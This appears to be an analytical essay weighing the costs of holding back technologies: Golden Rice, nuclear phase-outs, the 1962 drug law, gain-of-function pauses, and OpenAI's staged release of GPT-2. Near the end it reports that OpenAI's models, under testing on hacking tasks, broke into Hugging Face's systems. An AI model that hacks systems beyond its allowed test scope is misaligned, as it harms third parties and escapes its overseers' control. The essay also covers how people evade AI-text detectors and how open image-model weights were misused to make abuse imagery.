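Golden Rice is genetically engineered so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. These figures come from *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), which estimated what India had lost by not growing the rice.

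They assumed that Indian farmers could have started growing the rice in 2002, and that use would have grown slowly at first, then faster, then levelled off. They estimated the benefits from an earlier study's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice would save about 204,000 life years annually. A life year means a year lost to early death, or the equivalent in illness and disability. They valued each one at $500, a deliberately low figure, and discounted future benefits by 3% a year. Under these assumptions, introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million life years, compared with 4.14 million if it were introduced in 2012. The difference is about 1.4 million life years, worth $707 million. Without discounting, it is 2.0 million life years.

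Wesseler and Zilberman describe the 1.4 million as lost "over the past decade", but they calculated it by valuing the whole stream of benefits and then delaying that stream by ten years. As with the filter, part of the loss comes after the delay ends, while use is still catching up, so the loss by 2012 would have been smaller. Their optimistic scenario, however, implies benefits almost seven times as large.

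They also used quasi-option value to ask what could have made waiting worthwhile. On their assumptions, the Indian government must have feared hidden costs of at least $1.7 billion. They inferred this figure from the delay itself, so it is not independent evidence of what officials believed. They treated it as a measure of the opponents' power. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* went further, using the estimate to assign blame, and said the rice had been ready except for regulatory approval.

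The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover dispute that Golden Rice was ready. Breeders still had to move the new trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. GMWatch's *Bringing GM Golden Rice down to earth*, which criticises Wesseler's work, says release in India was "not on the horizon". WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* reports that in 2020 the rice still had no approval for commercial sale, no company to grow seed in quantity and no clear path to poor children. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, also question the assumed rate of adoption, because many of the families at risk do not grow rice or are unlikely to plant the varieties that carry the trait.

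Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation had delayed it. Because each separate insertion of the genes needed its own costly approval, developers had concentrated on one insertion and bred it into local varieties, although testing several at once would have been faster. This is a good point, since a crop can be unready because of the rules. But it changes the counterfactual, because a 2002 release would have required looser rules for genetically modified crops from the start, not only a quick decision by India about this one. It would also have used an early version of the rice, since scientists did not report the version with far more beta-carotene until 2005.

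At 204,000 life years lost per year, moving the assumed introduction date from 2002 to 2007 halves the undiscounted loss to about one million life years. If no suitable variety could have reached Indian farmers before 2012 under any plausible rules, the ten-year delay caused no loss. The published figure is best read as the loss if the breeders' hopes of around 2000 had come true.

Critics also said that other remedies for vitamin A deficiency made the rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that deficiency has fallen in places such as the Philippines, but reply that it remains common in South Asia and that the rice would be cheap. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, and a court there stopped it in 2024.

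### Nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan

Whether the technology was ready is not in question for Germany's nuclear phase-out, because the reactors were already running. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity within months. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

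To get this figure they trained a computer model on hourly data from German power plants. The model learned how much each plant produced at different levels of demand, fuel prices and renewable output. They then used it to predict what every plant would have done if the closed reactors had kept running, as Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains. An earlier comparison of this kind, printed by Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives these yearly figures in terawatt-hours:

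| Source of electricity | With the phase-out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86 | 139 |
| Hard coal | 118 | 90 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160 | 154 |
| Gas | 40 | 32 |
| Renewables and others | 176 | 176 |
| Net exports | 17 | 27 |

Coal replaced about two-thirds of the lost nuclear power. In the same comparison, there were about 1,140 more deaths a year from pollution with the phase-out than without it, mostly because of hard coal.

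Renewable output is the same in both columns, but the closures may have pushed Germany to build wind and solar power sooner. If so, keeping the reactors would have meant less wind and solar power and more coal burned than the table assumes. Deschenes writes that the main result holds after accounting for faster investment in renewables. The euro figure also depends on the monetary value placed on a life, which can't be determined from power plant data.

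The campaign group WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* attributes a total of 19,200 premature deaths to the policy from 2011 to 2025, or about 1,400 a year, which is close to the figure Winters printed. Estimates are much more disputed when they assume a different energy policy altogether. Jan Emblemsvåg calculated that Germany would have spent about €600 billion less on its energy transition if it had kept its reactors instead of speeding up renewables. Fraunhofer ISI's *Critical response to the scientific article* calls that analysis scientifically untenable. Jarvis and colleagues' counterfactual is easier to defend because they changed one decision and left the rest of the electricity system alone.

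After the Fukushima accident, every nuclear station in Japan stopped, and utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths during very cold weather. Deaths from the extra air pollution would be additional.

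Their 2019 working paper estimated that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself, but the abstract of the published version omits this comparison. It was a poor test of the shutdown, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths from cold should be compared with the deaths another accident might have caused, multiplied by how much the shutdown reduced the chance of one. Any sensible policy would also have stopped some reactors for safety checks, so only part of the loss resulted from the decision to stop them all.

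### The drug lag

Medicines raise a further problem, because a rule that slows development can prevent drugs that nobody will ever identify. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to show that a new drug worked, as well as being safe, before selling it. Congress also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tests on people and removed the time limit on the agency's decisions. Critics later called the resulting delay the "drug lag".

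Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many they would have introduced without the law. He built a model that predicted the number from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available, and fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the period after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

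Fifteen years of data provide little support for such a firm conclusion, especially since the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. But the model accounted for that earlier drop, and a comparison with Britain gives the conclusion some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

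Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors taken in by false claims would prescribe a drug less once they learned the truth. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that few of the drugs had been a waste of money. Seidman's 1977 review of the dispute, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, gives the resulting yearly sums. The law saved patients about $100 million on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300 million to $400 million through the loss of new drugs and of information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

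Seidman's description of how doctors choose drugs casts doubt on the step about waste. Doctors do not pay for the drugs, rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them, and generally cannot learn much from experience without large controlled trials. If an illness usually clears up by itself, a doctor may prescribe a useless drug for it for years without finding out, so steady demand would not be evidence that the drug works. Peltzman checked his result against experts' evaluations of the drugs and reached the same conclusion, which answers part of this objection.

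Peltzman's 1973 article leaves out safety, the concern that had led to the law. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Peltzman tried to include such disasters in a longer study, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many there would have been with or without the law.

Thalidomide is weak evidence for the 1962 law, because an FDA officer had already kept it off the American market under the old one. But the old law allowed loosely supervised trials. About 20,000 Americans received the drug in them, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken it. The 1962 law's controls on testing addressed that danger, whereas Peltzman's figures mostly concern its requirement to prove that drugs work. An evaluator could therefore accept his estimate and reject only that requirement.

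In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan returned to the question using cases where regulators had sped up approval. He found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Faster approval is unusually valuable in a pandemic, when so many people are waiting and each month matters so much, so this result is weak evidence of the value of speeding up an ordinary drug.

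### The influenza pauses

No one has produced a usable estimate of what was lost through the halts in research on dangerous viruses. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to pause this work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

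The researchers stopped experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and stopped working with strains that already did. They kept testing strains found in nature. They ended the halt in January 2013, but laboratories funded by the United States had to wait a little longer for new government rules.

The second halt followed a series of accidents in US government laboratories. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers to pause work it had already funded. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said the halt had affected 21 projects and NIH later made exceptions for ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. The halt ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system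 for reviewing each proposal.

Estimates of the accident risk are too far apart to be much help. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that such work would start a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied with a calculation for his own work that implied one pandemic in about 33 billion years. If each of the 11 projects without an exception counts as one laboratory stopped for three years, the chance that the halt prevented a pandemic was between about 0.3% and 3% on the first estimate, and about one in a billion on the second. On either estimate, there would probably have been no pandemic if the work had continued, so we cannot tell who was right from the fact that none occurred between 2014 and 2017.

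The value of the lost knowledge is just as hard to estimate. Supporters said the experiments would show which mutations to watch for in wild birds and help in choosing vaccines. To value a delay, an estimator would have to know what the stopped experiments would have found, whether health officials would have acted on it, and whether a pandemic that the findings could have made less severe would arrive before researchers caught up. There are no sales or user numbers to start from. The US government commissioned a long study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which compared the risks of different experiments but described their benefits in words. The exceptions probably limited the loss, if NIH chose the projects with the most immediate use.

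A third halt began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. They missed the order's 120-day deadline. The order also ended funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran. The pause covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 halt had covered three kinds of virus. That summer NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying a useful finding could lead to deaths even without a new pandemic. The possible loss is therefore easier to describe than for influenza, but anyone estimating it would still have to guess which projects would have succeeded.

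### Unseen losses and missing disasters

The harm from holding back a technology is often harder to see than the harm from allowing it, which encourages decision-makers to hold back too much. A family in India cannot know whether Golden Rice would have saved their child's sight. In Germany, as Deschenes points out, people find it hard to trace an illness to a particular coal plant, while a nuclear accident is visible and easy to remember. He thinks this may help to explain why 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. Drug regulators are under similar pressure, because people harmed by a drug they approved can be identified and can sue, while people who die because a good drug was delayed appear to have died of their disease. The losses are just as hard to see when a company withholds an AI model that people would have used to repair their software.

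People judging the decision years later can be misled in the other direction. Individual lost benefits are invisible, but an economist can estimate their total from records of deaths, prices and smoke. An avoided catastrophe leaves no records, so the evaluator has a figure in the billions of euros for the lost benefits and none for the harm avoided, and can easily treat the missing figure as zero.

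A better approach is to ask how likely the catastrophe had to be for the restraint to be worthwhile. If a major reactor accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, closing the reactors was worth the €3 billion to €8 billion a year it cost only if it removed a yearly risk of 0.6% to 1.6%, or one accident every 60 to 170 years from the eight reactors closed in 2011. By then the world had seen two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, eight reactors would have one such accident in roughly 900 years. Two accidents are little evidence for estimating a rate, and German reactors may have been safer or less safe than average. Still, the risk had to be at least five times the historical one, which supports the conclusion of Jarvis and colleagues that only a large overestimate of the danger could justify the closures. Nobody can do the same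 calculation for the influenza halts, because the harm done by waiting is unknown and the estimates of risk differ more than a millionfold.

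## The staged release of GPT-2

The decision to withhold GPT-2 is easier to judge than the influenza halts. While OpenAI was withholding the largest version of the model, it measured some of the risks it feared and published the results. It then released that version to everyone, so observers could also see how people used it.

### What the model could do

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, the largest version could continue in the same style for a page or more. On subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did badly on technical subjects and sometimes repeated itself, changed topic for no reason or described fires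 burning under water.

GPT-2's test scores left room for disagreement about how big an advance it was. In one test, LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only by following the whole passage. GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with 59% for the best earlier program and over 95% for people. That gain looks small, but GPT-2 also cut the record perplexity on the test from 99 to 8.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a program is in effect choosing between.

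Besides fake news, impersonation and abuse, OpenAI feared spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away information such as passwords. It had little direct evidence for most of these fears, which were largely guesses based on how convincing the samples looked. However, it had trained a copy of GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating for a chosen type of product, which is most of what a seller of fake reviews would need.

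The company published only the smallest version, which was less than a tenth the size of the largest, and withheld the training data and training code. It admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. The company promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not promise to release any larger versions.

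### Four steps in nine months

OpenAI first described a staged release in May, when it published the second version and began sharing the two largest versions with partners who worked on AI and security.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew or believed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model might help people deceive others on a large scale, but this one was much weaker |
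| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model about this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size version |
| November | 1,558 million | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Each version was two to three times as large as the one before. When the steps are small, how people use one version is a fair guide to how they will use the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan in 2025 that gradual deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's later models would meet that condition, but the four sizes of GPT-2 mostly did.

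### What the measurements could detect

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions. On a ten-point scale, the average score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This was sensible, because once the 774-million version was public, releasing the full model could add only the harm that its extra ability made possible.

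The same reasoning becomes risky when repeated, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one could eventually release a dangerous model without ever taking a step that looked large. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, over four times the increase from the last step. The survey also measured only whether readers believed the text. A spammer might care more about how many bad samples they had to throw away, and a larger model could save them a lot of work without making the best samples more credible.

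An earlier Cornell test compared GPT-2's articles with real ones. In one group, 72% of people judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from The New York Times. A person had helped select the GPT-2 samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign. OpenAI said that findings like this made it more cautious, although it reported them in the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version. The test showed that someone with the model could produce believable fake news, but not how much cheaper this would be than hiring a writer, which determines the marginal risk.

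OpenAI also built a detector to distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing. It recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. The accuracy must be so high because people write most of what a detector has to check. Suppose a website receives a million comments, of which a machine wrote 10,000, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 9,500 machine-written comments and 49,500 human ones, so 84% of the flagged comments will be human. At 99.9% accuracy, only 9% will be.

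The detector would probably do worse against someone trying to avoid it. They could train GPT-2 further on their own material, which lowered the detector's accuracy, or change how the model picked its words. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and expected this trend to continue. The detection research therefore usefully warned about later models but gave the public little protection from GPT-2.

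The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California tested a more specific danger by training GPT-2 further on writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. This was almost inevitable because a language model imitates the text it is trained on, so the study was unlikely to find GPT-2 safe. OpenAI's summary doesn't compare the output with the propaganda that extremists already write. The researchers also found that detection software, though inaccurate on individual texts, could give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that a group was using a model.

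OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no cases of misuse and no sign that anyone was writing software to carry it out. Such monitoring can catch people who discuss their plans openly. It would probably miss an intelligence agency, or a spammer whose messages passed for human writing, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know about every threat.

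The lack of public misuse seen in the monitoring was also only indirect evidence that the largest GPT-2 was safe to publish, because only OpenAI and its partners had that version until November. The credibility ratings partly made up for this, since they showed that the 774-million-parameter version, public since August, was almost as convincing. But less than three months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

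The number of outside groups that had reproduced GPT-2 was probably the most useful measurement for deciding how long to wait, since withholding a model only delays access until someone else publishes an equivalent. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five such groups. It could count only those it managed to reach, and it complained that it was often unclear whom to contact.

Several organisations had followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a version of its text generator that was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. OpenAI's latest release had become, in effect, a size limit, but the two Brown University students ignored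 it and published their copy. The slow release may have led to more copies, as Jack Clark suspected, but it also persuaded some groups that already had a model to keep it private.

OpenAI had given three purposes for the delay, and it achieved them to very different degrees. It analysed the risks as the models grew. Researchers got time to work on countermeasures, and in May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, so they could study the larger models' text without having the models. But the detectors they had by November were not good enough for general use. The third purpose was for the public to learn to trust text less, and OpenAI reported no attempt to measure whether this happened.

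### Verdicts from 2019 to 2025

In its 2019 reports, OpenAI mostly judged the release process. In August the company called the combination of staged release and sharing with partners a likely "key foundation of responsible publication in AI". In November it said it hoped its example would help developers of more powerful models. Neither report claimed that the delay had prevented any misuse.

Critics at the time accused OpenAI of harming open research and of exaggerating the danger, either for publicity or through poor judgement. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, published the day after OpenAI's announcement, was milder. It made a case for releasing the model because that side had so far received little thoughtful input, but its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it.

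The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model, and then a reply by a Stanford student, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (Zelikman, 2019). Zelikman agreed with critics that most of the improvement came from extra data and computing power rather than new ideas, and that someone would probably put a copy online within a few months. He also agreed that the governments and large companies that could do most with such a tool could afford to build their own. He still supported withholding the model, partly because he wanted the field to argue about release while the stakes were fairly low. He suggested giving it to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research, which is similar to what OpenAI began doing in May.

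Zelikman was right about the copies, but he also predicted that publishing a complete model of this kind would basically flood sites like Reddit with realistic fake posts. OpenAI published one that November and no such flood followed, which counts heavily against such a confident forecast.

In 2024, Clark judged the decision he had helped to announce more harshly. He thought OpenAI had named the right misuses but had expected them too soon and overestimated how much they would matter. He blamed this partly on his colleagues asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when very few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Misuse became common only after interfaces such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. He wrote that the most disruptive use so far was producing low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

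Clark also thought that OpenAI "didn't do enough experiments to justify each misuse". OpenAI had compared synthetic news with real news, but had warned about impersonation without testing it. This is the most serious criticism by the ex ante standard.

In March 2025, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to a view it had since given up, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by practising on weak systems, treating them as though they were dangerous. The company now expected steady progress, in which developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching how people use it.

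Miles Brundage disputed both this history and the lesson OpenAI drew from it. According to Nolan, he wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with the company's current approach and that none of it had depended on expecting a sudden jump. The documents from 2019 mostly support him. In its February announcement, OpenAI cited near-term misuse as its reason for withholding the model and did not mention a sudden jump. Clark remembers that his colleagues saw GPT-2 as a sign of all the stronger models they could build by scaling it up, which implies steady progress. From May onwards, OpenAI released one version, studied it and then released the next, much as it recommended in 2025.

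But OpenAI's account has some basis. Practice was one of the company's aims, since it called the February decision an experiment and justified the last stage partly as a test case for others. A developer that withholds a model for practice is being more cautious than that model alone requires. Brundage's description of an incremental release also fits the events after May better than it fits the original announcement, in which OpenAI released one small model and explained why it was withholding the rest.

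Nolan reads the 2025 post as saying that the early critics had been partly right. OpenAI made a narrower claim, that its caution had been outsized relative to the model's apparent power. Someone could accept that and still think the caution was sensible, given how uncertain everyone was about the model's real effects. Mowshowitz warned that people will respond too late to a real danger if they conclude only that OpenAI looked silly, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

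### Whether it was worth it

OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full GPT-2 model was reasonable on the evidence it had, mainly because waiting cost little and publishing the weights was irreversible. Suppose the delay cost researchers and companies $3 million and prevented a third of the harm the full model would have done in those nine months. The delay would then have been worthwhile if the expected harm without it exceeded $9 million. OpenAI would have found it hard to rule out that much harm from a new tool that might help fraudsters in many countries.

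OpenAI could have learned more before it decided, though. The credibility survey required only samples and people to read them, so the company could have arranged one before the announcement. It could also have compared phishing messages that people wrote with and without the model. Neither experiment required releasing anything, so the need to learn from public use does not excuse leaving them until later.

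The case for waiting also weakened over the nine months. By August, more than five groups had reproduced GPT-2, so withholding it reduced the danger by less. By November, others had published models of similar size. The final three months of delay are hard to justify as protection from misuse, and OpenAI explained them by the value of completing the experiment. That value is hard to check, but other groups copied the staged approach, which is some evidence for it.

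The best evidence of what the delay prevented comes from the period after it ended. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and no wave of misuse followed. If people did little harm with it then, they probably would have done little in February. Defenders of the delay could argue that it had prepared people for the model, but this is unlikely to explain much of the lack of misuse, because the detectors were still unreliable and nobody had shown that the public had become more sceptical. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, but the delay still probably prevented very little.

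The harm from withholding the larger versions was probably small too. People built useful things with the versions they could get. Deep TabNine, for example, used GPT-2 to complete programmers' code, and Hugging Face used it for a conversational demonstration. People who needed the largest model lost more. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Zelikman quotes OpenAI's Nick Cammarata, who felt sad about the tinkerers who could have built new applications with it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled in The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026) that the announcement had annoyed him because he could learn little about GPT-2 without access to it.

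The staged release also led to duplicated work. Clark cites a public estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019. If five groups each spent that much only because they could not download the original, the total would be $250,000. The actual waste was probably lower, since some groups would have trained a model anyway to learn how.

Later misuse has little bearing on this. By Clark's account, people did nearly all of it with much better systems, and no delay in releasing GPT-2 would have stopped them. He calculated that by 2024 training an equivalent model cost about $250, and Willison (2024) put the figure at around $20 in *GPT-2 five years later*.

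Clark concluded from the falling price that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. That is a good argument against withholding such a model permanently, but a weaker one against a short delay. If the price fell steadily from $50,000 to $250 over five years, it halved about every eight months, so a copy would still have cost more than $20,000 when the nine months ended. That price would not have stopped a company or a government, but it would have deterred many small-time fraudsters.

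The downside of the staged release may be much larger if an evaluator counts what OpenAI did afterwards. After GPT-2, the company didn't publish the weights of another language model for more than five years. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for another open model, "our first since GPT-2", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The GPT-2 decision may have made it easier for OpenAI to keep later models closed. But a company that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to keep them closed anyway, so it would be unfair to blame all of those five years on a 2019 decision about misuse.

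### GPT-2 as a precedent

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Within about a day, the user surprisetalk (2026) had posted a seven-year-old headline, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One reader replied that someone should make a compilation of such moments. Comments like this show how some of the people who follow AI most closely remember the GPT-2 episode, but they are poor evidence of what most people thought.

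The headline was more confident than OpenAI, which had written of "concerns about malicious applications" and said it wasn't sure it was right. By July 2026, Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'* was citing GPT-2 as the start of a marketing tactic that stressed the "apocalyptic danger" of OpenAI's products. None of the misuses OpenAI had listed was apocalyptic. Remembering the warning as more dramatic than it was makes it seem to have failed more completely, which is a good reason to check the original text before using GPT-2 as a precedent.

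In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) thought the comparison failed for a different reason. He called the GPT-2 decision caution "born out of ignorance", because OpenAI did not know what its model could do, whereas Anthropic was withholding Mythos because it did know. The contrast is useful but slightly overstated. OpenAI knew quite well what kind of text GPT-2 produced, but mostly did not know what people would do with it. A developer can measure a model's abilities thoroughly and still be wrong about how people will use it.

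In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then revealed that its own models had carried out the break-in while it was testing them on hacking tasks, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Thickstun told Hindustan Times that this was primarily a public-relations story, part of a campaign that had begun with GPT-2. In his view, OpenAI calls its technology dangerous so that investors and governments will think it is powerful.

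Thickstun may be right about OpenAI's motives. But Hugging Face, the victim, reported the break-in five days before OpenAI commented on it, so OpenAI could not have created the story for publicity. Thickstun also accepted that language models were becoming good at finding security flaws. His doubts about how OpenAI presents danger are reasonable, but GPT-2 has no bearing on whether the break-in occurred.

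### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Critics of the GPT-2 decision sometimes treat it as a case of crying wolf. If it made people ignore later and better warnings, that would be another drawback of the restraint. Some of the most direct evidence comes from weather forecasting. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado follows. After they adjusted for other factors, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much areas typically differ, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

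Surveys have produced less consistent results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves after a warning. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

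Both surveys also found that people's beliefs about the local false alarm ratio were only weakly related to the actual ratio. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, since people can hardly lose trust in response to a record they don't know. They might still pick up habits from neighbours or remember a few vivid failures. Simmons and Sutter's results have the advantage of being based on deaths and injuries rather than questionnaire answers, but they don't establish that distrust was the cause, because areas with many false alarms could differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

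*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests a partial remedy. In its experiment, participants used forecasts and advice to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing helped. In 2019, OpenAI gave no probabilities for the four misuses it warned about. If it had given, for example, a 5% chance of serious misuse within a year, a year without any would have looked much less like a failed warning.

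These findings may not transfer well to AI. People in tornado-prone areas can hear many warnings about the same danger from the same public agency. AI companies give fewer warnings, about different dangers, and they sell the product they are warning about. That profit motive might make people lose trust in them faster than in weather forecasters. On the other hand, a single false alarm gives people little to judge by, and the studies compared places that had received many warnings.

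Suppose someone has no idea how often AI developers' warnings are correct, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Before hearing about GPT-2, they should give the next warning a one in two chance of being correct. If they count GPT-2 as a false alarm, this falls to one in three. That is a noticeable drop, but it is still a high chance of serious danger. The calculation also assumes that the next warning is of the same kind as the one about GPT-2.

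The harmless release of GPT-2 is usually weak evidence against a warning about a much stronger model. GPT-2 often became incoherent within a page, and people misusing it would have produced harmful text that they could already write by hand. A model that can break into computers gives some attackers an ability they did not have before. The danger also need not grow in proportion to a model's abilities. It may stay close to zero until a model can complete a whole attack without expert help, and then rise quickly. One harmless release of a model far below that point provides almost no evidence of where the point is.

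The GPT-2 case is better evidence about the forecasters. Clark's main lesson was that he and his colleagues, some of whom now work at Anthropic, were poor at predicting when misuse would arrive and how severe it would be. It is fair to discount their predictions on those two points. There is much less reason to discount a claim that outsiders can test, such as a list of flaws a model has found in a particular program.

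## Comparing restricted AI releases with open ones

OpenAI first withheld the full GPT-2 model and later published it, so observers could compare the months before release with the months after. That comparison is impossible when a developer never publishes a model's weights. A similar model that someone else released without the restriction then gives the best evidence of what full release would have done. The harm people did with that model can stand in for H₀, the unobserved harm that would have occurred without the restraint. Countries that did little about the Year 2000 bug allow the same kind of comparison.

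### What can spoil the comparison

No two developers release the same model to the same people at the same time. A free download attracts hobbyists with powerful computers, while a simple web page attracts almost anyone, so a difference in misuse may partly reflect a difference in users. If one model comes out a year after another, defenders are better prepared and criminals more practised. And if a developer both publishes a model's weights and takes less care over its training data, an observer can't easily tell which choice caused the harm.

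The two models can also affect each other. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an image generator. Company A keeps its model behind filters that stop all of them, but Company B publishes an equally good one, and 600 of the 1,000 misuse that instead. With B's model available, A's filters prevent very little misuse, because much the same 600 people would misuse one model or the other if A published its model too. Comparing A's zero cases with B's 600 would wrongly credit the filters with preventing 600. The comparison is a fair guide to what would happen if every developer held back, but not to what one developer achieves by holding back alone.

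### Two image generators in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company ran it on its own servers, let people in gradually from a waiting list, and, according to Solaiman, offered API access seven months later. The weights of Stable Diffusion, a similar program from Stability AI, were public by the end of August.

A developer can keep an image generator from making sexual pictures by leaving pornography out of the training data or by blocking certain requests. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and has it removed, reported in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) that OpenAI used both methods and that they worked well against such imagery. Neither method is secure once people have the model's weights.

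The foundation's analysts examined one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. The analysts assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough to pass for photographs. These figures cover only one forum for one month, so they show that the misuse was substantial but not its total extent.

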